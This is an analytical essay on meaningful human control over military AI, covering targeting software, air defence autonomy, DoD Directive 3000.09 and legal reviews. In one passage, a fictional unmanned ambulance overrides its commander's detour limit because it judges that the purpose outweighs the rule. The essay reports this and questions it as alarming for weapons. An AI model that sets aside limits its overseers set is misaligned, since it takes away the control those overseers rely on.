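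Defenders of these systems can reply that staffs have always worked from lists that someone else drew up. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The New York Times points out that this error also involved old data and that nobody could blame AI for it. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, agrees that the principles behind the new tools are not new, but warns that as the tools spread, they risk trading human consideration for speed.

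Software can also run checks that staffs could never have done by hand. It could compare recent satellite images of every site on a list with older ones, or look up every address in public maps and business directories, and send anything odd to an analyst. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they hoped for such checks. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures since Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

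This reply has a good deal of merit, since old-fashioned lists did not guarantee human judgement and a simple automated search might well have found the school. But it depends on what commanders do with the time that software saves. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such tools his people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. That is less than two minutes of analysis in an hour's work. If software did all the collecting, the same people could spend the full hour analysing one target, or they could analyse more than 30 targets as briefly as before. Both would count as a success by some measure, but only the longer analysis would improve the check on each target.

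The record from Iran suggests that commanders used at least some of the gain to strike more targets. They might also have checked each target more closely, which is possible with enough staff, but the reports of ignored warnings suggest that they did not.

CNN's account also matters for the design of the extra checks. If officials were already dismissing alerts, another alert that a hurried officer could dismiss would not have saved the school. A stricter design would remove a site from the strike list once its last verified image passed a certain age, and restore it only after a named analyst had examined a new image. This would have delayed some strikes on the first day of the war. Commanders would need an exception for mobile targets such as missile launchers, which could be lost during the delay, but not for a fixed building beside a naval base.

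## What makes human control meaningful?

People had a chance to stop both the strike on the school in Minab and the missile that hit the British Tornado in 2003, so they had formal control of both attacks. Campaigners coined the phrase "meaningful human control" because people can have formal control but little real control. Philosophers, lawyers and military researchers have since proposed several tests for meaningful control, and a weapon can pass one and fail another.

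### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 Lord Astor, a defence minister, promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A month later the British campaign group Article 36 replied in *Killer Robots* (2013) that the promise did not fit the Ministry of Defence's own guidance. It quoted a 2011 doctrine note in which the ministry called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the evidence of its own sensors, without asking a person. The ministry thought this would be legal if the system applied the laws of war properly.

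The group asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, and set out three minimum requirements. The people who plan and carry out an attack must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been proposed as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

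The words "individual attacks" are important because Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several objects, but says control stops being meaningful when a machine carries out several attacks that each require somebody to consider the target and its surroundings at the time. It also calls setting a machine's parameters "clearly not sufficient". The government seemed more comfortable with parameters. According to Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister told Parliament in June 2013 that a few defensive systems could operate in automatic mode, but that a person was always involved in setting the parameters.

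Above all, campaigners wanted to rule out cases where a person presses a button without knowing or choosing anything. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) says control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) give the clearest example in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person fires every shot without knowing what the weapon is aimed at or why.

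### What the people in charge must know

Horowitz and Scharre based their own conditions on how armed forces already use weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide, and relies entirely on sensors and computers for information. They argue that the pilot is still in control because he or she uses that information, along with knowledge of the weapon and the situation, to judge whether to fire.

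Under one proposal, human control must meet three conditions to be meaningful. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Finally, engineers must have designed and tested the weapon for effective control, and the armed forces must have trained its operators properly.

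These conditions resemble Article 36's, but they do not require a positive human action for each attack. At least 30 countries already had defensive systems that could fire under human supervision without anyone pressing a button for each target. Horowitz and Scharre count these systems as under human control because people set their rules of engagement, decide when to activate them and can turn them off.

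### Whether the weapon responds to human reasons

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from philosophical work on free will. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if it results from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. A man with a severe fear of open spaces, for example, may know he ought to go out and help a stranger in the street but be unable to, because his decision process does not respond well enough to a reason he accepts.

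Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and its users as a single decision process and apply two conditions to it, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. Suppose a commander wants to call off a strike if children are present. The system tracks this reason if both of these statements are true:

- If children were present, the system would detect them and the strike would not go ahead.
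- If no children were present, the system would not report any.

Both statements are about what would happen if the facts were different, so a correct result today is not enough. The philosophers illustrate this with an image classifier trained to distinguish wolves from huskies. It did well on its usual photographs only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. No system is perfectly reliable, so somebody also has to decide how reliable it must be.

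A system can be under meaningful control if it follows the reasons of its operator, its designers, or the legislators who set its limits. A system under such control can still do terrible things if it is ordered to.

Tracing means that investigators can follow an outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understood it and can fairly be held responsible for what happened. A drunk driver who cannot avoid a crash is still responsible for it because they chose to drink before driving. An officer who has no time to think during an attack may likewise be responsible for having accepted that situation earlier, or the responsibility may lie with a designer who misled the officer about what the system could do.

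### Control that varies, and control spread over many people

Some scholars of law and ethics would vary the required control with the weapon and the situation. They use a scale of five levels, adapted from one by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
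4. A program selects and attacks the target unless a person stops it.
5. A program attacks under goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, depending on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how predictable it is. A system that shoots down only missiles and operates in a predictable environment might operate at level 4. Level 5 would almost never be acceptable.

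Other writers look for human control in the whole targeting process rather than in the last person involved. Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, includes every stage from setting objectives to assessing the strike. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) cites Ekelhof's work with Giacomo Persi Paoli when it describes targeting as a networked exercise with several stages. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report a similar view from Roorda, who thinks that armed forces can preserve control by following NATO's targeting procedures. They contrast it with the view of Asaro and others that an operator must always take a "near-time decision" to begin each attack.

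Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* extends the process back to the writing of the software. Designers exercise judgement when they choose training data and lay out the operator's screen. Commanders do so when they restrict a weapon to a certain area, period or type of target. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and stop it if necessary, but in some ways they have the least control, because they may be tired, overloaded or too slow to keep up with the machine.

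### Command instead of control

A commander may also be able to make the important decisions before the fighting starts. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. The commander would rehearse with the weapon in simulations, slowed down so that a person could follow each of its decisions. The commander would then authorise what the weapon may do and specify what it may not, with expert advice and without time pressure.

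Beyond a signature, Devitt requires the commander to be free from coercion and manipulation, to know the relevant facts and to be capable of the job. A commander who received only part of the information could not take responsibility for the result, just as a patient cannot properly consent to a treatment that a doctor has misdescribed.

Devitt acknowledges a weakness in the medical comparison. A good deal of evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to achieve what matters to patients, because illnesses develop in ways that nobody discussed. War is at least as unpredictable. She replies that people can restrict a machine to a few well-understood functions, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement.

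In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the same phrase for a looser arrangement. They start from "mission command", the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them work out how. A commander would give a machine an intent and some limits, and the machine would choose how to act within them. They argue that insisting on direct control wastes the advantages of autonomy, and that such control may be impossible when an enemy is jamming communications.

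Hepworth and colleagues give the fictional example of an unmanned vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. When a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent, the vehicle's message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the purpose is to save the soldier, and the commander approves afterwards. They present this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is. But the machine itself put the commander's purpose above the commander's limit, which would be alarming in a weapon.

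### Two cases

Specific cases make the differences between these tests easier to see. In the first case, an air defence battery is in automatic mode under weapons tight, and software identifies which targets are hostile. Eight missiles approach, and the supervising officer has about 5 seconds for each, as in the earlier time budget.

In the second case, a program has compiled a list of 1,000 buildings, and officers in a targeting cell must approve each one before anybody attacks it. They have 20 minutes per building. The file contains the coordinates, a category such as "barracks" and an image, but not the date when anyone last confirmed who uses the building.

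| Test | Automatic battery | Targeting cell |
|---|---|---|
| Information, action and accountability for each attack | Probably fails | Fails on information |
| Informed decision, tested system, trained people | Passes if the testing and training are good | Fails on information |
| Tracking and tracing | Passes if it would spare a friendly aircraft and somebody answerable understands it | Fails |
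| Control graded by weapon and situation | Passes only if it is limited to missiles | Fails unless people choose among alternatives |
| Control across the targeting process | Depends on the planning | Depends on earlier checks |
| Directive given in advance | Passes if the commander has rehearsed it and it is recent | Offers no good reason to skip a check |
| Judgement embedded in design and testing | Depends on the identification criteria | Depends on the data and the display |

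#### The battery

The main problem by Article 36's standard is that no person starts each individual attack. One could argue that an officer who switches the battery to automatic mode as eight missiles approach starts a single attack on eight objects. That argument is reasonable if the officer has just looked at the tracks, but much less so if the battery has been in automatic mode all afternoon.

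Horowitz and Scharre would probably accept the battery, because a human can make the informed decision when activating it. The 5 seconds then matter less than the quality of the testing and training. The Patriot batteries of 2003 would have had trouble meeting this standard too, because of their crews' training and their overly broad criteria for identifying missiles.

Under the tracking condition, an evaluator would ask what the battery would do if one of the eight tracks were a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Patriot failed in almost exactly this situation in 2003. A battery that reliably held its fire would pass, and the supervising officer would contribute to tracking only by catching mistakes that the software missed. A battery with no supervisor could therefore meet the tracking condition. The tracing condition also requires a person who understands the system, but this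 person could be a designer or a commander who is nowhere near the battery.

Under the graded standard, the battery could operate at level 4 if its automatic mode were limited to missiles. If it could also attack crewed aircraft, or if airliners were using the same airspace, a person would have to approve each target. Weapons tight is not enough to allow level 4, because it restricts the battery to hostile targets, which can include crewed aircraft.

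Those who look for control in the wider process would examine decisions the officer never made. The crew at the console could not have changed the Tornado's badly planned route home, however careful they were, but a better route might have made their decision unnecessary.

Devitt's directive suits the battery well, since there is no time to deliberate during the attack and plenty beforehand. Its weakness is that the situation may change after the commander signs. If unexpected changes occur at random, at an average rate of *λ* per hour, the probability that at least one has occurred after *t* hours is

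1 − *e*^(−*λt*)

Suppose an unscheduled friendly aircraft enters the battery's area once every ten hours on average. The chance that one has arrived since the commander last considered the situation is about 2 percent after ten minutes, 10 percent after an hour and 45 percent after six hours. A directive for this battery should therefore either expire quickly or specify what the battery must do when such an aircraft appears. The same issue arises with loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving at a target. The anti-personnel models that Bode examined could stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours.

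The approach of Hepworth and colleagues is riskier here. If a battery with the same initiative as their ambulance were told to protect the airfield, it might fire at an unidentified aircraft after losing contact with headquarters, because losing the airfield would defeat the commander's purpose. For weapons, the software should not be able to relax limits such as weapons tight, which is closer to Devitt's version.

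#### The targeting cell

The officers in the targeting cell take a positive action for every building, and have 240 times as long to do so as the officer in the battery. But they still do not meet Article 36's requirement for information, because the file does not show why the program proposed the building or what is there now. They would also have difficulty meeting Horowitz and Scharre's second condition, since they cannot judge whether a strike is lawful without knowing who uses the building. They could rely on an analyst who had recently checked who uses it, because Horowitz and Scharre let people depend on each other's work as long as this does not become "blind trust".

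The cell also fails the tracking condition. If one of the barracks had become a school last year, the program would still show it to the officers as a barracks. At Minab, one analyst reportedly knew the crucial fact, but the system as a whole did not respond to it.

On the graded standard, approving a program's selections is level 3, which falls short of the default. It could be acceptable if people had already chosen the targets and the officers were only confirming that nothing had changed, but here the program compiled the list. The program could reach level 2 by offering several buildings for each objective and letting an officer choose. This might not be much of an improvement, because an officer who picks one of three poorly documented buildings knows no more about each building than one who approves or rejects a single building.

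Ekelhof's approach is more lenient towards the officers, since a quick final approval may be enough if others have examined the building carefully. It also makes the assessment harder, because an investigator has to establish what each earlier reviewer actually checked. Under the embedded-judgement view, the investigator would trace the judgement back to whoever decided that the display did not need a date.

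An advance directive would be hard to justify for the cell. Devitt designed such directives for machines that act too fast or too slowly for people to follow, and neither problem arises with a list of buildings. A commander who authorised strikes on everything labelled "barracks" would needlessly give up a useful check. The mission command version could reduce the commander's control further, because Hepworth and colleagues envisage a machine that divides up its mission and delegates the parts to other machines. A commander might then know the purpose of the strikes but not which buildings would be hit.

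#### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement is about when humans must exercise control. Article 36 wants somebody to consider each attack close to the time it happens, while Devitt and Just Security accept decisions made much earlier. The right answer probably depends on how fast the relevant facts change. At the earlier rate of 1 building in 200 changing use each year, a given building has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of having changed use in the past week. A week-old check of a building is therefore much safer to rely on than an hour-old check of the sky over the battery.

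The tests also assess different things. Those from Article 36 and from Horowitz and Scharre mostly assess what people know and do, while tracking assesses how people and machines behave together. The battery, which leaves its officer almost no time, can therefore do better on tracking than a cell that gives its officers 20 minutes.

Tracking has the practical advantage that testers can measure it. They can add a simulated friendly aircraft to the battery's radar picture, or add a building to the cell's target list that recent images show is a school, and see whether the attack still goes ahead. They should also check that the battery still fires at real missiles, because a battery that never fired would pass the friendly-aircraft test.

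But reliable software would not satisfy everyone. Article 36 argued in 2013 that the laws of war depend on moral judgement, for example when a commander weighs expected civilian deaths against a military advantage, and that these laws get their force from people who could break them and choose not to. On this view, people ought to make these decisions themselves, even if a machine would always make the right ones. The argument is much stronger for the targeting cell, which makes such judgements about buildings with people in or near them, than for a battery shooting at uncrewed missiles over empty ground.

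### Is the phrase too vague?

The most common objection is that nobody knows what "meaningful" means. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition, "meaningful human control" could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". "Control" is also unclear, because people often don't say what is to be controlled. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), notes that the phrase could refer to weapon systems, to their critical functions or to individual attacks. The battery's officer may have good control over the weapon system, and be able to switch it off at any time, but little control over any individual attack.

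Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* describes how a NATO research team tried to make the idea of meaningful human control more precise by dividing it into six dimensions, each a matter of degree. These are a person's freedom to choose among possible actions, ability to change what the system does, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict its behaviour.

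Assessing control along these dimensions shows differences that a pass-or-fail test would hide. The battery's officer can change what the system does but has hardly any time to do it. The officers in the cell have time, but they can act only within the list and they understand the situation poorly. An engineer could use these differences to see that the battery needs earlier warning and the cell needs better information. The dimensions don't establish how much of each is enough, or whether plenty of one can make up for a lack of another.

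Defenders of the phrase can reply that the laws of war already rely on broad standards. Devitt mentions that international courts judge whether an attack was proportionate by asking what a "reasonable military commander" would have done. Courts and armies have made that standard usable by applying it to particular cases, and could do the same for meaningful control. This is a good reply to the complaint about wording, but a more careful definition would not settle the disagreement about the battery. That disagreement is about whether a decision made an hour earlier is good enough, and any precise definition would favor one side.

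Bode sensibly suggests first defining what each person is there to achieve. A supervisor might be there to catch malfunctions, to slow the process down or to take responsibility, and these jobs need different tools. Five seconds may be long enough to notice that a battery is firing at an empty patch of sky, but not to weigh the risk to a village under the interception.

### Did any past weapon meet the standard?

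Horowitz and Scharre also object that hardly any weapon in history would meet some versions of the standard. In 2014 the campaign group International Committee for Robot Arms Control said that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock.

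The objection works against "full" awareness, but Article 36 asked only for "adequate" information, and Horowitz and Scharre themselves prefer that wording. The comparison with the rock is also of limited help, because a person throwing a rock has already chosen the target and the rock lands a few seconds later. A battery in automatic mode selects its targets after the last human decision, perhaps by hours, so its users need some other way to ensure that it selects the right ones.

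Existing practice also does not prove that a standard is acceptable. If every weapon in common use counts as controlled by definition, armed forces can lower the standard just by buying more automated weapons. Bode and Watts made this criticism of air defence, and Bode has since extended it to loitering munitions and decision support systems. Horowitz and Scharre count supervised defensive systems as being under meaningful control, but in a footnote they cite Patriot's shootdowns in 2003 as a real example of a failure for which nobody might be held accountable.

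History shows that a workable standard of human control has to allow for uncertainty and for weapons that nobody can call back, but it does not show that 5 seconds and an abort button are enough.

### If everyone has some control, who is responsible?

The accounts that spread control over many people face a more serious objection. Suppose the battery shoots down a friendly aircraft. The designers knew that their software occasionally mistook an aircraft for a missile, but expected the crew to catch such errors. The commander chose automatic mode because the software had passed its tests. The officer trusted the software because the army had trained its officers to. Each of them relied on someone else's check, and perhaps none acted unreasonably.

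Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a gap. They argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a weapon, so there is always a chain of responsibility, and they would ensure accountability at the level of the whole military unit. They are right that people made decisions at every stage, but a person can contribute to a death without deserving punishment for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and the designers, the commander and the officer may each lack at least one of these. A unit can change its procedures and a state can pay compensation, but neither step holds a person to account for a crime.

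Horowitz and Scharre would hold each person responsible for their own part. The commander would answer for choosing automatic mode, and the officer for supervising it. This is fair and would be enough in many cases, but it does not help when the fatal mistake falls in a gap between two people's jobs, as the missing check for old data reportedly did at Minab.

The person closest to a failure may also be wrongly blamed for it. Boardman and McNeish describe "nominal" human control, in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy or to act as a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand after Patriot shot down the F/A-18 may have been in this position. Devitt would not hold people responsible if their reduced role left them without the freedom, awareness or ability to act properly.

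The tracing condition is a better answer because it applies before an accident. If nobody in the chain both understands what the system can do and can fairly be held responsible for it, the system is not under meaningful control, and the armed forces should not use it until somebody does. Boardman and McNeish include recording who is responsible for an AI system's effects among the ways to maintain control. For the targeting cell, this could mean naming an officer who is responsible for the age of the information on the list and has the power to remove a building from it. For the battery, it could mean that the commander who selects automatic mode signs to accept responsibility for the area, the types of target and the time the permission expires.

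## Do the rules for weapons apply to battle management software?

American weapons policy covers software that can open fire by itself, but probably not software that only advises people what to attack. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons applies to an air defence battery in automatic mode, for example, but probably not to a program that lists 1,000 buildings for officers to approve, however much the officers rely on it. The laws of war apply in both cases, because they bind whoever plans or orders an attack, whatever tools that person uses.

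### Which version of the directive is in force?

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

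A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rapid rewrite could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce that risk if the new text shortened testing or limited people's ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Tan (2026) preferred a modest update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* and noted that people often confuse the directive's categories.

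### Judgement instead of control

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon much as campaigners do, as one that can "select and engage targets" without further human input once switched on. This expressly includes weapons that a supervisor can override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that steers itself to the aircraft a pilot chose is semi-autonomous.

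Designers of both kinds must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the United States treats the word as flexible, and that human judgement does not require manual control of the weapon. People can exercise that judgement when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

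The stricter accounts of meaningful human control require a person to know certain things and take some action in each attack. Under the American standard, the person can exercise judgement well before the attack. Suppose an officer studies the airspace at noon and switches a battery to automatic mode, and the battery fires at three o'clock. The Pentagon could say that the officer exercised appropriate judgement over that shot, while the campaign group Article 36 would probably say that nobody controlled it. The looser test that Horowitz and Scharre proposed is closer to the American standard. This is unsurprising, since Horowitz was the Pentagon official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

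NOTUS also reported that in June 2026 an official described the directive as keeping a human "in the loop". That phrase is not in the directive. Its procedure for approving autonomous weapons shows that it does not require a person to approve every attack.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing an opportunity to clarify the standard. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that the wording had not changed since 2012 and was central to the American position at the United Nations, so changing it would have been significant. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, NATO uses a similar phrase, "appropriate levels of judgment and care", whereas 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025.

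The directive's detailed requirements are more useful than its general standard. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The display must show trained operators what the system is doing and which actions they have to take themselves. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing.

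### The senior review and its exceptions

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

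Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. Some supervised systems that defend bases with people in them, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones are also exempt. To be exempt, a system defending a base or a crewed ship must attack only "materiel", roughly equipment rather than people, and must be intended to stop attacks that are very fast or involve many weapons at once.

The exception makes sense given how little time a crew may have, but it is in tension with the definition of supervision, which requires that operators be able to stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In the earlier example of eight missiles flying at 500 metres per second, a person had 0.4 seconds for each, so the exception covers the attacks in which supervision is likely to be weakest. The Pentagon could reply that a system shooting only at missiles endangers few bystanders and must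 still pass ordinary testing. This is fair if the system can reliably distinguish missiles from other objects.

Outsiders cannot tell how demanding the senior review is. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. After the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had. Developers may have avoided building weapons that would need the review, or the exceptions and waivers may have covered everything they built.

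### Three products

| Product | Does the directive cover it? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence battery in automatic mode | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | No, if it is supervised, defends a base or ship and attacks only materiel |
| Tool that ranks targets for approval | Probably not | No |
| Software that can send drones only against targets an operator picks out | Yes, as part of a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
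| Software that can also send drones against any tank in an area | Yes, as part of an autonomous weapon | Yes, unless waived |

The directive exempts some automatic fire at "materiel" from senior review, but it does not specify whether that term includes crewed aircraft and leaves the definition to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. On a broad reading, a battery could fire automatically at crewed aircraft without a senior review, rather than only at missiles and drones. The narrow reading is safer, because Patriot systems twice misidentified aircraft as missiles in 2003.

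Golden Dome would stretch the exception further. An orbiting interceptor that attacks missiles shortly after their launch from another country would be hard to describe as defending an installation locally. If it could choose its own targets, it would probably need the senior review or a waiver.

**The ranking tool.** The directive covers only weapon systems. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, people and services they need to work. A bomber can drop its bombs without a program that ranks buildings, so the program is probably not part of the weapon system.

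The directive, however, lists "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets" among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons. Ranking code could therefore fall under the directive if it ran inside a missile launcher's control station, but not if the same code ran on a separate server and sent out coordinates. Even if the directive covered the code, the senior review would not be required, because an operator selects each target. The requirements for testing and clear displays would still apply, and might lead engineers to fix problems such as an undated target file.

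A tool that the directive doesn't cover is still subject to softer guidance, including a 2021 memo with six tenets on responsible AI. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October audit by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, of 10 weapons and tools from more than 300 AI projects. The 10 included systems for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. Officials on four projects said the requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the product after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The director of the audit confirmed that the tenets are not binding rules. The office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its 10 posts by February.

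Software that directs armed drones is almost certainly part of a weapon system, since the drones need it to attack as a group. How much autonomy it has depends on what the spoken order can mean. If an officer tells it to destroy three tanks she has marked beside a bridge, she has selected a specific group of targets, and the software is acting semi-autonomously even if it decides which drone attacks which tank and when. If she tells it to destroy any tanks in the valley, the software selects the targets, since the directive says explicitly that a type of tank is not a specific target group.

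A product that accepts both orders needs the senior review, because the exception for semi-autonomous weapons does not apply to a product with any autonomous mode. Engineers could avoid the review by making the software reject the broader order, but they would still have to prevent a narrow order from becoming a broad one by accident. If three different vehicles are beside the bridge when the drones arrive 20 minutes later, software that looks for "three tanks by the bridge" may attack vehicles the officer never saw. The directive does not cover unarmed scout drones, though they may be what finds the tanks.

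CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon still thinks of an autonomous weapon as the drone or munition, even though the decision to strike increasingly lies in the software that commands it. The paper proposes a definition that explicitly includes such software if it can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

For the drones in this example, the change would mostly clarify the existing rule. It would not cover the ranking tool, because a person still has to approve each target. CSIS also says the directive should cover any AI agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would cover the ranking tool, but perhaps also a program that plans fuel deliveries. A more workable change would be to keep the senior review for autonomous weapons and apply the testing and display requirements to any software that proposes specific targets.

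### Is advice a "means or method of warfare"?

International law has its own requirement to check new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. (The campaign group Article 36 borrowed the name but has no role in these reviews.)

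More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States has not, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those that are exempt from the senior review. A new air defence system or group of armed drones would therefore need a legal review.

Lawyers disagree about whether a ranking tool needs a review under Article 36. One argument for review is that the words "means or method" would be unnecessary if the article covered only weapons. In 2003 Justin McClelland, a British army lawyer, proposed extending reviews to equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has since argued for reviewing AI decision support systems, because they can affect how armed forces comply with the laws of war.

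The argument against applying the rules for weapons to this software is that many things, such as maps, telephones and weather forecasts, influence an attack without being a means of waging it, and no state reviews every one of them. A ranking tool also harms nobody unless a commander acts on its output, and the commander already has a legal duty to reject an unlawful target.

That last point is weaker if the commander cannot tell which targets are unlawful. A review could deal with this by treating the tool and the planned procedure for using it as one method of warfare. A program that proposes people as targets might pass if analysts spend 20 minutes on the evidence for each name, but fail if they spend 20 seconds confirming that the person is a man. Maps and telephones would rarely need a review under this approach, because armed forces do not usually use them to generate proposed targets.

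Updates are another problem because engineers can retrain a ranking model every week, while a legal review may take months. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review for an autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially from what officials approved. A similar rule could work for legal reviews of software, but someone would have to decide which changes are substantial, perhaps by rerunning a fixed set of test cases after every update. Few states publish their reviews, so it is hard to know how they treat such software now.

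### What the commander still has to do

A favourable legal review does not make any particular strike lawful. The commander still has to apply three rules from the law of targeting, which the Protocol sets out in detail. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the Protocol, but the basic rules still bind them as customary law, which comes from the general practice of states.

**Distinction** requires an attacker to direct attacks only at military targets. If there is doubt about whether a building that normally has a civilian use, such as a school, is being used for military purposes, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that it is not. Software can undermine this rule by concealing the doubt. An officer who sees "barracks" beside a set of coordinates has no obvious reason to doubt the label, but might hesitate if it read "barracks, last confirmed seven years ago".

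**Precaution** requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available. A battery crew with 43 seconds can do very little, so its commander has to take most precautions beforehand, for example by limiting automatic mode to a certain area and type of target. A great deal is feasible when the target is a fixed building that has been on a list for years.

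Better software can also raise the standard. If a program can compare old and new satellite images of every building on a list overnight, it is harder to argue that the check was infeasible. For the school in Minab, an internet search might have been enough of a check. If commanders knew that the intelligence was old and ignored repeated warnings, as CNN's sources alleged, their defence would be even weaker. That would still not prove a war crime, since prosecutors generally have to show what the accused knew or intended.

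**Proportionality** prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software may help by estimating how many people are in a building, but it can't settle what is excessive. Suppose that a program scores each target as

*M* − *wC*

where *M* is its military value, *C* is the number of civilians expected to die, and *w* is the weight that somebody has given to each death. Target A has a military value of 10 and eight expected deaths, and target B has a value of 6 and one expected death. Target A ranks first if *w* is less than about 0.57, and target B ranks first if it is more. The person who set *w* has therefore made a moral judgement on the commander's behalf, perhaps without realising it.

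The law also requires a judgement about each attack, which a ranking does not provide. The commander may therefore have to reject the highest-scoring target on the list, or all of them. A commander who approves the top 10 without seeing *M*, *C* and *w* has not made that judgement and would have to rely on someone else having made it for each target.

### Bills in Congress

Senators introduced several bills on military AI in June 2026, including the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill includes provisions based largely on a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted the provisions.

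The draft would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard and the senior review into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer change them by itself. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its selection of targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses, and could not use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

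According to NOTUS, the draft still does not explain what human judgement would look like. It lists the machine's features in detail, but a system could have all of them and still leave its operator too little time to use them. The record-keeping requirement is the most promising provision for decision support software, if the final law applies to such software, because investigators could use the records to establish whether AI had a part in a strike.

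Logging near misses could also fill a gap in the evidence on air defence, where accident reports leave out the false alarms that crews correctly reject. But the law would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work as expected, and the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

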